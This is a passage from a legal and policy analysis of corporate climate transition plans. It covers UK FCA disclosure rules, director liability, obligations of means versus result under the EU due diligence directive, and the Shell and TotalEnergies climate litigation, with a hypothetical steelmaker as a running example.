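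More than a year later, the government had still not announced a decision. In September 2026 it opened a wide consultation on company reporting, but Slaughter and May's *Modernising Corporate Reporting* (2026) notes that the consultation leaves the pledge on transition plans to future communications. On 5 November 2026 BusinessGreen's *'Now is the time to deliver'* (2026) reported new calls for the prime minister to keep the promise, which the article traces to COP26, the UN climate summit Britain hosted in 2021. Legislation would still take time after a decision, because the government has said it will consult again on the details.

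The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets, said in a January 2026 consultation that it would be inappropriate to require listed companies to publish transition plans while the government was considering the matter (FCA, 2026). It proposed requiring a statement on whether they have a plan instead, and kept this in its final rules of 30 September. A company with shares in one of the main listing categories must say in its annual report whether it has published a transition plan and where to find it. If it has not, it must explain why, according to *FCA Finalises Sustainability Disclosure Rules For Listed Companies*, a legal briefing on Mondaq. Under the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026), the rules apply to accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, so the first reports will appear in 2028.

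| Rules | Company with a plan | Company without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| CSRD and ESRS | Disclose the plan | Say whether it will adopt one and, if so, when |
| IFRS S2 | Disclose information about the plan, its assumptions and dependencies | Disclose how it intends to meet any climate targets it has |
| FCA listing rules | Say where the plan is, or explain why it is unpublished | Explain why it has not published one |

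The FCA weakened the rest of its proposed climate rules. It had proposed to make reporting under the British version of IFRS S2 mandatory, except for Scope 3 emissions. Under the final rules, all reporting under the standard is "comply or explain", so a company can leave out a required disclosure if it says what is missing and why. Mondaq's *UK FCA Abandons Mandatory Climate Reporting For Listed Companies* attributes the change to concerns about the burden on smaller companies and London's competitiveness as a place to list shares.

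The steelmaker could therefore tell readers where to find its plan but leave its assumptions about scrap and gas out of its annual report, as long as it gave reasons. It would have to describe any steps it was taking towards disclosing them, but not say when it expected to do so. The previous rules required a timeframe, but the FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) omits this requirement. Without a date, a company can repeat the same explanation every year without missing a deadline.

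### The argument for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure point out that a plan contains information about a company's future profits that outsiders lack. An investor in the steelmaker would want to know that it intends to spend €3 billion on new plants, and how much it will have to pay for its carbon emissions if the plants open late.

Investors then have to use the information. A fund that expects the arc furnaces to save money may pay more for the shares, while a bank that doubts the supply of scrap may charge more for a loan. But investors mainly price the transition's effect on the company, which can differ greatly from the company's effect on the climate. If emitting carbon is cheap, an honest plan to reline the old blast furnaces might raise the share price. Investors do not count the losses of a farmer whose land floods unless a carbon price, a court or a customer makes the company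 pay for its emissions.

Managers must also care enough about the share price or the cost of borrowing to change what they build. The published plan has to be true as well, since investors who rely on a false plan will reward the wrong companies. The argument therefore depends on some penalty for false statements.

ClientEarth's *Corporate transition plans and legal liability* (2025) explains how English law limits a listed company's liability to investors for what it publishes. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the company is liable for an untrue or misleading statement only if its directors knew that it was untrue or misleading, or were reckless about whether it was. A director is reckless if they don't care whether the statement is true, but not if they honestly believe it, however unreasonable the belief. The investor must prove the director's state of mind. The investor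 must also prove that they relied on the published information when they bought, held or sold shares, and lost money as a result.

Suppose the steelmaker reports in 2026 that it will open its direct reduction plant in 2029, and the board shelves the project in 2027. If the directors meant what they said in 2026, the company is not liable for the statement. If they had already decided not to fund the plant, investors who bought shares because of the announcement could have a claim. So could later investors if the company kept publishing the old date after 2027. But the claim would fail if the directors sincerely believed an absurd forecast of the scrap supply, which means the company would not be liable for the "greenwishing" that the Transition Plan Taskforce warned about.

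Under section 463 of the Companies Act 2006, a similar test protects directors from personal liability for what they write in certain parts of the annual report. According to CMS's *UK Government Publishes Final Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026), the test applies automatically to UK SRS disclosures in a company's strategic report, the part of the annual report that describes the business and its prospects.

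### Silence, vagueness and safe harbours

The main objection to disclosure duties is that they make it safest for a company to say little. "We will open a plant with a capacity of 2 million tonnes in 2029" is much more likely to turn out false than "we are exploring lower-carbon steelmaking". Companies worry that scientific methods will change, that suppliers' emissions data will prove wrong, or that the government will fail to build infrastructure they relied on. A company that publishes no plan avoids these risks. English law adds to the imbalance because a shareholder can sue over a reckless statement in a plan, but must prove dishonesty, which is generally harder, to sue over an omission.

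One reply is that the law can offer a safe harbour, a rule that protects a speaker from liability if stated conditions are met. The recklessness test already protects honest forecasts in this way, so ClientEarth argues that companies exaggerate the risk of liability. Companies can reduce that risk further by stating the specific uncertainties behind a forecast and correcting it when circumstances change. The steelmaker could say that its 2029 date depends on the grid operator, which would put it in a much stronger legal position if the connection came late.

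ClientEarth adds that silence has legal risks too. Claimants have sued directors for failing to manage climate risk, and companies for making vague claims to be "net zero". It cites a count of more than 2,600 climate cases worldwide, 70% of them filed since 2015. The count does not show how many the claimants won, and ClientEarth is not a neutral judge of the risk to directors because it brings some of these cases itself.

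It also accepts that claims might increase if disclosure became mandatory, because companies would make more statements for investors to challenge. It argues that this would not increase companies' liability, because the test for each statement would stay the same. That is legally correct, but it would not reassure a finance director, whose company has to pay to defend every claim, including those that fail.

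Safe harbours therefore help when companies stay silent for fear of being sued over an honest mistake. They do not address other motives for silence, such as wanting to hide investment plans from competitors or not wanting to admit that the company does not intend to change. Extending the protection to all forecasts, even dishonest ones, would also weaken the case for disclosure, because investors would have little reason to believe the forecasts of honest companies.

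Some evidence suggests that companies do not always stay silent when the law allows it. In its January consultation, the FCA said that listed companies' climate disclosures had improved consistently since it introduced comply-or-explain reporting in 2021. It gave this as a reason to make most climate reporting mandatory, but later changed its mind. Around a third of respondents wanted mandatory reporting on wider sustainability matters and warned of under-reporting without it, according to Mondaq's *The UK Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026). Both the improvement and the warning concern sustainability reporting in general, which a company can often base on figures it already collects, whereas a transition plan requires the board to make decisions first.

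Lawmakers can make plans less vague by prescribing what they must contain. A steelmaker that has to disclose its key actions and how they fit its financial planning cannot just say that it is "exploring" options. But as long as companies may choose to have no plan, each extra requirement also gives them another reason not to have one. Under the CSRD, the steelmaker has to explain how its 35% target is compatible with the 1.5°C limit, while a competitor that has never set a target can say in one sentence that it has no plan.

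## Effort or outcome: what a duty to carry out a plan demands

Article 22 went beyond disclosure by requiring companies to carry out their plans. How much this demanded depends on whether the duty was an obligation of means or an obligation of result. The distinction comes from civil law, the family of legal systems, including those of France and the Netherlands, that rely mainly on written codes. French lawyers use it to classify duties, and the jurist René Demogue made it well known in the 1920s.

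Under an obligation of means, a person must make a certain effort. A doctor must treat a patient with proper care but does not promise a cure. Under an obligation of result, a person must bring about a stated outcome. A haulier who agrees to deliver a crate of glass has failed if the glass arrives broken, however carefully the driver drove.

Whether a duty is one of effort or outcome largely decides who has to prove what. A patient who sues must normally prove that the doctor was careless, because the illness may have continued despite good treatment. The owner of glass carried by a haulier only has to show that it arrived broken. To escape liability, the haulier must then prove that an outside event caused the damage, usually one it could neither have foreseen nor avoided.

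Suppose the hypothetical steelmaker promises a 35% cut in emissions by 2030 and delivers 18%. Under an obligation of result, a campaign group could prove its case with two figures from the annual report, whereas under an obligation of means it would have to show what a diligent steelmaker would have done differently. The company would hold much of the evidence for that, in board minutes, capital budgets and letters to the grid operator. Article 22 did not assign the burden of proof, so the difficulty of proving a breach would have depended on each country's law, including how readily its courts order defendants to hand over documents.

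### How Article 22 combined the two

Article 22 contained both kinds of obligation. Elbert de Jong, a professor of private law at Utrecht University, analyses them in *The Shell Case and the Corporate Climate Transition Plan Obligation*, published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. He classes the duty to adopt a plan with targets as an obligation of result. A company without a plan could not have defended itself by saying it had tried to write one. The duty to update the plan every 12 months was presumably also an obligation of result.

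Aligning the business with the 1.5°C limit and carrying out the plan were both matters of effort. In the article itself, however, "through best efforts" described the aim of making the company's business model compatible with 1.5°C and did not directly qualify the words "put into effect". Recital 73, in the preamble, called the requirements an obligation of means and accepted that companies might miss their targets "where this is no longer reasonable". This excuse is wider than the haulier's, since a target can become unreasonable long before it becomes impossible.

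Lawyers disagreed about how much effort "best efforts" required. ClientEarth (2024), in a guide for governments writing the directive into national law, interpreted it as a stricter standard than "reasonable efforts". It said a company had to explore every feasible route to compatibility, and that the climate goal could outweigh commercial losses. *Legal Scholars Concerned about the Weakening of Article 22 CSDDD* (2025), a letter sent that May by academics who opposed the Commission's proposal, described a milder duty to act in good faith and implement the plan to the best of the company's ability.

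Suppose the steelmaker could cover a two-year delay in its grid connection by renting gas-fired generators for €200 million. On ClientEarth's reading, the company would have to seriously consider renting them and could not reject the option merely because it would reduce profits. On the milder reading, it could probably decline to rent them if it had sound reasons.

ClientEarth campaigns for stricter climate rules, and the directive did not rank different kinds of effort. But governments also seem to have thought that "best efforts" was demanding. The draft mandate that the Council of the European Union discussed in June 2025 replaced that phrase with "reasonable efforts". It defined these as the efforts one could expect of a diligent party, and specified that they did not include every possible effort. The change would have had little purpose if the two phrases meant the same thing.

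### Three claims against a company

De Jong wrote before the repeal, when the Commission was proposing only to remove the words "put into effect". He identified three possible claims against a company under Article 22 and expected that claimants could bring them in the civil courts, at least in the Netherlands.

The simplest case is that the company has no plan, or has a plan without targets. The court only has to compare the document, if there is one, with the legal requirements. It does not need a view on how fast steelmakers should cut emissions, and it can order the company to adopt a plan by a fixed date. The same reasoning would probably apply to the steelmaker's missing targets for 2035 to 2050.

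A claim that the targets are inadequate is much harder to decide. The court would have to examine the company's reasons and scientific methods, and judge whether its targets represent its best efforts to meet the climate goals. De Jong describes two ways of reading the law:

- On the stricter reading, companies must follow the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the EU's climate goals and the advice of the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, even where these are not specific to their industry. A company that wants to depart from them must give compelling reasons. The board has recommended that the EU cut its emissions by 90–95% between 1990 and 2040, so the steelmaker would have a lot of explaining to do.
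- On the looser reading, companies choose their own targets. They need only be "consistent with" the science and "take into account" the board's advice. A claimant would probably have to show that no validated pathway supports a 35% cut.

EU rules for particular industries add a further difficulty. The steelmaker already pays for its emissions under the EU's carbon market, and might argue that complying with that market's rules is enough. According to de Jong, lawmakers never said whether such rules fully determine the targets a company must set under Article 22.

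De Jong also proposes using the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone action against serious harm. A court would ask whether the company was using uncertainty about targets as an excuse for cutting emissions too little. This would help against a company that refused to set any serious target until scientists agreed on one. It would help less against the steelmaker, which has a target and could cite a pathway for heavy industry, because the principle does not supply a number to replace 35%.

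The remaining claim is that the company has not carried out its plan. The court would mainly examine what the company did, and could largely take the targets as given. If the board shelved the direct reduction plant, a judge could find a breach without deciding whether 35% was enough. But a company can protect itself from this claim by writing an undemanding plan, so the claim is most useful where courts are also willing to hear challenges to weak targets.

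### Four test cases

The table compares two duties in four situations. One is an obligation of result to reach the 2030 target. The other is an obligation of means to use best efforts to carry out the plan.

| Situation | Duty to reach the target | Duty to carry out the plan through best efforts |
|---|---|---|
| The grid connection is late and the company misses its target | Breach, unless the law excuses the delay | Probably no breach if the company did what it could |
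| The company never funds its plan | No breach until it misses the target | Breach once the failure to act is clear |
| The company lowers its target every year | No breach if it reaches the lowered target | Depends on its reasons |
| The company meets its target by selling its dirtiest plant | No breach | Depends on what the plan said |

To judge the steelmaker's late grid connection under an obligation of means, a court would ask when the company applied for it, how hard it pressed the grid operator, and whether it looked for another source of power. The Council's draft would have protected companies further by barring authorities from judging a plan inadequate because of later events the company could not reasonably have foreseen, or because of other factors outside its control.

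Under an obligation of result, the steelmaker could try to plead an outside event, as the haulier can, but it would struggle to say that a delay to the grid connection was unforeseeable, because its plan lists the connection among its assumptions. According to ClientEarth, disclosing such assumptions would help protect the company against investors' claims, but here it could weaken the company's defence.

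An unfunded plan is the easiest case for an obligation of means. If the steelmaker's plan says it will spend €3 billion on new plants, but its capital budget includes nothing for them three years in a row, a court does not need to wait until 2030 to act. The directors might reply that banks refused to lend. The court could then ask how many banks they approached and whether the company paid large dividends in the meantime. If the obligation were to reach the 2030 target, a claimant might have to wait until the deadline, when it would be too late to build the plants.

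Suppose the steelmaker lowers its target from 35% to 29% in 2027, to 23% in 2028 and to 17% in 2029. Its 18% cut in 2030 then meets the target, so an obligation of result does little to constrain a company that can lower its own target.

An obligation of means does not fully solve the problem, because the company may have a plausible reason for each reduction, such as expensive gas one year and a fall in steel prices the next. The 1.5°C aim sets some limit, but the parties would disagree about where it lies.

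A non-regression rule prevents a company from weakening its own plan. The idea comes from environmental law, where it restrains governments from lowering existing protection. The Paris Agreement contains a related expectation that each new national contribution will go further than the last. De Jong thinks it would make sense for courts to apply such a rule to company plans, given how far the world is from meeting its climate goals. He adds that the rule would not be enough alone, since a company could keep a target that was too low from the start.

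An absolute ban on lowering targets would also give companies a reason to start with low ones. A board that can never go back on 35% may prefer to promise 20%. Climate Action 100+ is an investor group that presses large emitters to cut emissions. Its *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* quotes one commentator who accepts that companies may adjust their targets when energy demand and government policy change, but criticises those that remove them altogether. A conditional rule could reflect this difference, for example by letting the steelmaker lower its target only if an assumption stated in the original plan had failed, and only by the amount due to that failure.

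A company that sells 1.4 million tonnes of blast furnace capacity to a competitor satisfies an obligation of result, even if the competitor keeps running the furnaces. Under an obligation of means, the company has not carried out its plan if that plan promised two new plants. However, it could have written a different plan that presented the sale as one of the "changes in the product and service portfolio", which the directive listed among the actions a plan might contain (European Union, 2025).

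Better accounting would catch this case more reliably than either kind of duty. Under the GHG Protocol's corporate standard, a company that makes a significant sale should recalculate its base year as if it had never owned what it sold. The steelmaker's 2024 emissions would be restated from 9.36 to 6.08 million tonnes, the same as in 2030, so its reported cut would be zero. NewClimate Institute (2025) criticises emission targets more broadly as open to creative accounting. It warns that short-term Scope 3 targets in particular may reveal little about a company's effort or impact without further evidence. This is a reason for courts to examine a company's actions as well as its emission totals.

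### Whether deleting "put into effect" would have mattered

Before lawmakers repealed Article 22, some people argued that the Commission's milder proposal would have changed little. A plan is a decision about what to do, so a board that adopts one without intending to carry it out has arguably not adopted a plan. The Commission's wording still required the plan to include "implementing actions", and the Council's draft referred to actions "planned and taken". The company would also have had to report its progress every year. De Jong believed that a duty to implement the plan would have survived under Dutch law.

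The weakness of this argument is that a board can sincerely adopt a plan and later abandon it. Directors who shelve a plant they once fully intended to build did adopt a plan, and whether they had to carry it out is a separate question. A court would also have noticed that lawmakers had deliberately removed the words that settled that question. *Legal Scholars Concerned about the Weakening of Article 22 CSDDD* concluded that "mere paperwork" would have been enough to comply.

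Even if Dutch courts had continued to require implementation, courts elsewhere might not have. De Jong expected national legal systems to take different approaches. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre opinion piece *Ambiguous language on climate transition plans in omnibus proposal must be removed* likewise predicted that countries and companies would interpret the new wording differently. A Dutch steelmaker might have had to build its plant while a competitor across the border could legally choose not to carry out its own plan.

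Lawyers had raised a similar concern about an earlier draft of the directive, which gave supervisory authorities no power to review climate plans. In a summary published by the law firm Stibbe, Tomas Arons and Manuel Lokin argued that this left enforcement to private claimants, and that national courts applying national laws would create unequal conditions for companies. The proposal to delete "put into effect" would have kept supervision of the plan's adoption and design, but left disputes about its execution largely to private claimants and national courts.

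Çalık argues that the duty to act has survived in another form even after the full repeal, because a company that publishes a plan in effect commits itself to following it. Investors and courts may well hold the company to what it has said. But this commitment is narrower than the old duty, because it does not bind a company that publishes no plan.

### Why legislators choose duties of effort

Legislators have good reasons to ask for effort. A company cannot build the national grid or set the price of gas, and no single company can limit global warming to 1.5°C. With maximum fines of at least 5% of turnover, an obligation of result could have punished a steelmaker severely for someone else's delay. It would also have encouraged companies to choose targets they were certain to reach. Even *Legal Scholars* (2025), a letter of 23 November from academics who opposed the repeal, urged the EU to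 keep the "best efforts" standard rather than impose an obligation of result. It argued that companies with robust plans would be better placed to show that they were meeting their duty to cut emissions.

Critics reply that nobody can enforce such a duty in practice. The company knows far more than the claimant about what it could have done, and it can give a respectable explanation for almost any delay. Judges are also reluctant to tell directors how to spend €2.5 billion. Courts routinely apply obligations of means to doctors, but they can ask other doctors what good practice requires. Few steelmakers have replaced their blast furnaces, so a court would find it harder to say what a diligent steelmaker would do.

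Weak supervision makes the problem worse. ClientEarth warned that if authorities looked only at a plan's adoption and content, plans could become "a purely greenwashing instrument", and recommended that governments also give authorities power over implementation. The academics' November letter also called for authorities to monitor implementation and progress. A regulator that can demand board papers removes much of the company's advantage, though it still has to decide how much effort is enough.

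The word "unenforceable" is therefore too strong. A court or regulator could deal with the unfunded plan fairly easily, but would have much more trouble with a company that had done most of what it promised, only slowly. Legislators can reduce this difficulty by imposing obligations of result for steps the company controls. They could require the steelmaker's board to approve each plant's budget by a fixed date, and to publish its reasons within a month if it delays construction. An official could check both from the documents. The 35% cut itself would remain a matter of best efforts.

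## What courts order: the Shell and TotalEnergies cases

Campaigners have asked courts to enforce both kinds of obligation against oil companies. In the Netherlands, they won a 2021 order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by a set percentage, but an appeal court overturned it in 2024. In France, they relied on a law that requires very large companies to write a plan and carry it out. In June 2026, a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to complete its plan but declined to set the company a target.

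### The Dutch order against Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and several other organisations sued Shell in 2019. No statute required Shell to adopt a climate plan or cut its emissions by a stated amount, so the claimants relied on the general law of liability. Under Dutch law, a company can act unlawfully by breaching an unwritten duty of care, which requires it to consider other people's interests as far as those people can reasonably expect.

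On 26 May 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's net CO2 emissions by 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019. The order covered Scopes 1, 2 and 3. Shell had to achieve the cut in the group's own emissions (an obligation of result), but only had to make its best efforts to cut those of its suppliers and customers (an obligation of means). The ruling was the first to require a private company to scale back its climate impact, according to *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell’s duty to slash emissions* (Clark, 2026). The court applied the 45% cut needed worldwide to a single company and let Shell decide how to achieve it.

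The Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned the order on 12 November 2024, although it agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions. Fruytier and Cox (2026), the claimants' lawyers, describe the first part of the court's reasoning in *Notes of the Oral Arguments*. The court considered sources such as human rights law and international guidelines for companies. It concluded that Shell must make an appropriate contribution to the 1.5°C goal, and that the court could require more of Shell than of most other companies.

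The court did not issue an order based on this duty. For Scope 1 and 2 emissions, it saw no sign that Shell was about to breach its duty, because the company already planned cuts of roughly the size the claimants wanted. The remaining claim concerned Scope 3, which accounts for most of Shell's emissions.

The court did not think the global figure of 45% could be applied directly to Shell, because industries and companies can reasonably cut their emissions at different speeds. For example, if a company sells gas to a power station that used to burn coal, its own Scope 3 emissions rise while the world's fall. The court then looked at studies of the oil and gas sector and found that their figures varied too much. It said it could not set a percentage for a company such as Shell without a scientific consensus on the figure.

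### Choosing a number within the scientific range

Fruytier and Cox told the Dutch Supreme Court on 22 May 2026 that the Court of Appeal had used legal sources to decide that Shell had a duty, but then required scientific consensus to determine its extent. In their view, the court should have used the same legal sources for both questions. The scenarios differ because their designers made different assumptions about who should cut emissions first and which technologies will work, and a court can use legal principles to choose among those assumptions.

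They presented a table of the cuts that various scenarios require in oil and gas between 2019 and 2030:

| Scenario | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Tyndall report | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Low-demand scenario | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.5°C scenarios selected by Hawkes, recalculated | 28.5% | 33.2% |
| The same scenarios, developed countries only | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| 1.5°C scenarios, International Institute for Sustainable Development | 32.4% | 32.4% |
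| International Energy Agency, net zero by 2050 | 36.2% | 30.1% |

The lawyers argue that even the lowest figures are lenient on oil and gas. Some scenarios reach those figures by assuming that coal and developing countries will make unrealistically steep cuts, or that the world will deploy uncertain technologies on a huge scale. The lawyers say the precautionary principle and fairness to future generations are reasons not to rely on such assumptions, so the court should have treated about 30% as the minimum and could have gone up to 45%.

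They support the minimum with a rough calculation. Oil and gas cause 48% of the world's CO2 emissions and everything else causes 52%. If everything else cut its emissions by 60%, it would contribute 31.2 percentage points towards a global cut of 45%. The remaining 13.8 points would have to come from oil and gas, which is a cut of 28.75% in that sector.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the studies disagree. Judges often have to choose a figure when experts differ, and a defendant has less reason to object if the judge chooses the lowest one. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted a similar approach in the 2019 Urgenda case. It upheld an order for the Dutch state to cut emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020, the bottom of the range scientists had given for developed countries.

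It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the figures do not describe Shell. Every row in the table covers oil and gas across the world or a large group of countries. If the sector has to shrink by 30%, one company might shrink by half while another stays the same size. To make 30% a minimum for Shell, the claimants need another rule, that no large producer may do less than the sector as a whole. They support this rule with the principle that the strongest parties must take the lead, and with guidelines under which individual companies should aim for 45% or more. But the principle comes from treaties between states, and most of the guidelines are voluntary, so the Supreme Court would have to decide how much weight to give them against a company.

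### Would other sellers replace Shell?

The Court of Appeal also gave a reason for refusing a Scope 3 order that would have applied even if it had found a percentage. Shell sells fuel bought from other producers as well as fuel it extracts itself. It could meet a target by giving up part of this resale business, but the court found that other companies would then take over the trade. Drivers would burn as much petrol as before, bought from a competitor, so the change would lower Shell's reported emissions without lowering the world's. The same thing happens when the hypothetical steelmaker sells furnaces to a competitor that keeps running them.

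The court's finding is narrower than Shell's argument. As Fruytier and Cox summarise it, Shell says that acting would be pointless because others will meet any demand it leaves unmet. The court was considering an order that Shell could obey by reselling less. Its reasoning would not apply in the same way to an order to leave an oil field undeveloped, since a competitor cannot sell oil that stays in the ground. Other producers might pump more in response, which is a form of leakage, but how much more is a separate question.

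At the hearing, Cox argued for the claimants that an order would lower the Shell group's emissions, because Shell sets policy for the whole group and chooses what kinds of energy to sell. That is probably true, but it did not fully answer the court's finding, because the court's doubt was about emissions worldwide.

Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) points to a conflict between Shell's warning that an order would endanger energy supplies and its claim that other companies would supply the oil and gas instead. If competitors replaced all of Shell's fuel, there would be no shortage. Shell could answer that they would replace only part of it, or would take time to do so, but then the order would reduce emissions at least somewhat, and Shell could no longer call it pointless.

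### The Supreme Court appeal and the second case

The Supreme Court decides whether the Court of Appeal applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, without hearing the evidence again. If it finds an error, it may send the case to another court of appeal rather than set a percentage itself. Shell has filed a cross-appeal, so the claimants could also lose some of what they won in 2024.

Both sides filed their last written submissions on 17 July 2026. The court's independent legal advisers will next issue an opinion, which the judges do not have to follow. Milieudefensie expects the opinion by the end of 2026 and the ruling in the first half of 2027. A company given a 2030 target then would have about three and a half years to meet it, or less if the case went back to a lower court.

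In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed a second case against Shell, demanding that the company stop drilling for new oil and gas fields and reduce its emissions in steps between 2030 and 2050. The later dates allow for slow litigation. The demand about new fields avoids part of the resale problem, because Shell could not comply by selling petrol stations. However, the demand for stepwise cuts may raise the same question about percentages as the first case.

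### The French duty of vigilance

France passed its Duty of Vigilance Law on 27 March 2017. During the debates, members of parliament repeatedly cited the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment workshops for international brands. The 2013 collapse killed more than a thousand people. The law applies to French companies that have at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting those of their subsidiaries.

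Each of these companies must draw up, publish and effectively implement a vigilance plan. The plan must contain reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment. It covers harm that results from the activities of the company and its subsidiaries, and from those of subcontractors and suppliers with whom the company has an established relationship. The law lists five elements:

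- a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks
- procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers
- appropriate measures to reduce risks or prevent serious harm
- a system through which people can report risks
- a system for monitoring the measures and their effectiveness

The law has no dedicated regulator. Anyone with a legal interest can send the company a formal notice to comply. If the company has not complied within three months, they can ask a court to order it to do so. The court can add a financial penalty for each day of delay. Legislation in 2021 gave one court in Paris sole jurisdiction over these cases.

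TotalEnergies published its first vigilance plan in March 2018. That October, several associations and local authorities complained that it left out climate change. The company replied that climate change was a global problem the law did not cover, but agreed to address it in the next plan. The new plan covered Scope 1 and 2 emissions but not Scope 3. The complainants sent a formal notice in June 2019 and sued in January 2020.

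More than six years of litigation followed before any court ruled on the plan itself. A judge dismissed the claims as inadmissible in July 2023. A year later the Paris Court of Appeal allowed four associations and the City of Paris to continue, but excluded the other local authorities. At the trial in February 2026 the judges heard two economists and two climate experts who have written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The public prosecutor, who joined the case to give an opinion, argued that the law did not extend to climate change.

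### Why the vigilance plan was incomplete

The Paris Court of Justice (2026) rejected that view on 25 June 2026. The law does not define "environment", so the judges looked at what parliament had intended. The member who presented the bill had described protecting the planet as one of its central aims and referred to COP21, the conference that produced the Paris Agreement. The bill also drew on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guidelines for multinational companies, which treat greenhouse gas emissions as an environmental impact. The judges concluded that "environment" has its broadest meaning and includes climate change.

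TotalEnergies argued that no single company causes or can stop global warming. The court answered that the vigilance law imposes an obligation of means and requires a company to take preventive action against the serious risks to which its own activities contribute. It does not make a company responsible for all the warming since the Industrial Revolution. TotalEnergies also argued that climate information belonged only in its sustainability report, but the court said that reporting is a separate duty that does not narrow the vigilance law.

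The judgment also matters for the dispute over whether the CSDDD still covers climate change after the repeal of Article 22. The court called it "undeniable" that the "harmful emissions" in point 15 of the directive's annex include greenhouse gases from human activity, and said that repealing the transition plan requirement did not affect the general due diligence duties. Those who argue that the directive still covers climate change can now cite a court. But the court made these remarks only to support its interpretation of a French law, and it quoted point 15 without the word "measurable", which is the biggest obstacle to their argument. The judgment also refers to the repeal as a proposal, though Omnibus I had been in force for three months. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could give an authoritative ruling.

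After deciding that the law covered climate change, the court still had to decide which emissions the plan had to include. The law refers to harm "resulting from" the activities of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, but does not mention customers. TotalEnergies argued that motorists and power stations it did not control caused its Scope 3 emissions, and that these emissions were already somebody else's Scope 1.

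The court took "result" in its ordinary sense of a consequence or effect, and asked how closely producing oil and gas is connected with burning them. Companies extract oil to sell it, and buyers burn it, so in the court's view putting a barrel on the market inevitably leads to emissions, whenever and wherever it is burned. The judges cited the UK Supreme Court's 2024 Finch decision, which reasoned that oil that is never extracted cannot be burned. They therefore treated Scope 3 emissions as an effect of the group's own production, and did not need to extend the law to customers.

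The court also used TotalEnergies' own disclosures to establish that managing its Scope 3 emissions was feasible, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The company had reported these emissions since 2016, which showed that it could measure them, and it had acknowledged that it could influence them through its investments and its mix of energy products. Disclosure requirements can therefore produce evidence for enforcing a duty to act.

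The court did not object to double counting. A refinery, a haulier and a motorist can each influence the same emissions to some degree, so counting those emissions more than once encourages several parties to act. Double counting is acceptable in a map of risks, which is meant to show a company where it can make a difference, but it would inflate a total of the world's emissions.

The plan was hard to defend because it omitted most of the company's emissions. TotalEnergies reported 34 million tonnes of CO2 for Scopes 1 and 2 in 2024 and 342 million tonnes for Scope 3, so its risk map covered about 9% of the total. The plan's target of carbon neutrality by 2050 also counted only Scopes 1 and 2. The parties did not dispute that the company's measures for those two scopes were consistent with the EU's climate programme and the International Energy Agency's net zero scenario.

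The risk map is the first of the five elements, and the others depend on it, because a company that leaves a risk off the map has no reason to assess, reduce or monitor it. The TotalEnergies plan contained no measures for Scope 3 emissions. The court held that the plan was incomplete and so did not comply with the law.

This reasoning applies less clearly to companies that do not sell fuel. Debevoise advises steelmakers, among others, to check whether their plans adequately address Scope 3. If the hypothetical steelmaker were French and large enough, the law would directly cover its established ore and coal suppliers. Its customers' emissions would be harder to include because customers can shape steel with clean or dirty electricity, so selling steel leads to emissions less inevitably than selling petrol does. The reasoning is also weaker for fuel that a company resells, because somebody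 else extracted it.

### What the court ordered and what it refused

The court gave TotalEnergies six months from service of the judgment to add its Scope 3 emissions to the risk map, along with measures to address them. It imposed no daily penalty, though the claimants had asked for 0.01% of average annual turnover for each day of delay.

The court left much of the content to TotalEnergies. The claimants wanted the map to list particular dangers, including heatwaves, drought and flooding, but the court said the company should draw up any such list. Lehmen, in Verfassungsblog's *Mapping the Future* (2026), identifies other choices that the judgment leaves open, such as which climate scenarios to use in assessing severity and how to treat asset sales. The claimants had asked the court to make TotalEnergies adjust its emissions figures whenever it sold assets.

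The court also refused to prescribe measures. The claimants had asked for three versions, in order of preference:

- **A path from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.** By 2030 the company would cut gas by 25% and oil by 37% from their 2010 levels, measured either by production or by the related emissions.
- **The International Energy Agency's net zero path.** By 2030 it would cut gas by 22% and oil by 21% from their 2022 levels.
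- **Targets that the company would set itself.** These would have to be absolute, cover all three scopes, follow the scientific consensus and include milestones every five years up to 2050. The company would also have to quantify the investment behind them.

The first two would also have required TotalEnergies to abandon any new oil or gas field on which it had not taken a final investment decision within six months of receiving the judgment. The third closely resembles Article 22. In effect, the claimants asked the court to rule that French law imposed the transition-plan duty that the EU had just repealed.

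The judges held that the law gave them no power to order specific measures, because Parliament had left that choice to the company. They described the 1.5°C limit as an important benchmark for understanding what people expect, but as a goal that states had set for themselves. It was therefore not the court's role to set a target for TotalEnergies.

However, the formal orders at the end of the judgment are less final than this reasoning suggests. The court dismissed only the claims based on a neighbouring article about compensation and reserved its decision on all the others until the company completes its plan.

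One claim was brought under Article 1252 of the Civil Code, which allows a court to order reasonable measures to prevent or stop ecological damage. The court said it could not rule on this claim until it knew what the new plan contained. Torre-Schaub (*Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation*, Verfassungsblog, 2026) concludes that the court recognised Article 1252 and the vigilance law as parts of one preventive framework. That goes further than the judgment, which does not settle how the two fit together or whether a claimant under Article 1252 has to prove fault. The claim may still become important, because Article 1252 expressly allows a court to order measures, while the vigilance law, as these judges interpret it, does not.

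TotalEnergies announced on 27 July 2026 that it would appeal. The judgment is provisionally enforceable, so the company must still meet its deadline, which will fall around the end of the year if the claimants served the judgment promptly. The Paris Court of Appeal could still overturn the finding on Scope 3, in which case the company would have made additions to its plan that the law did not require.

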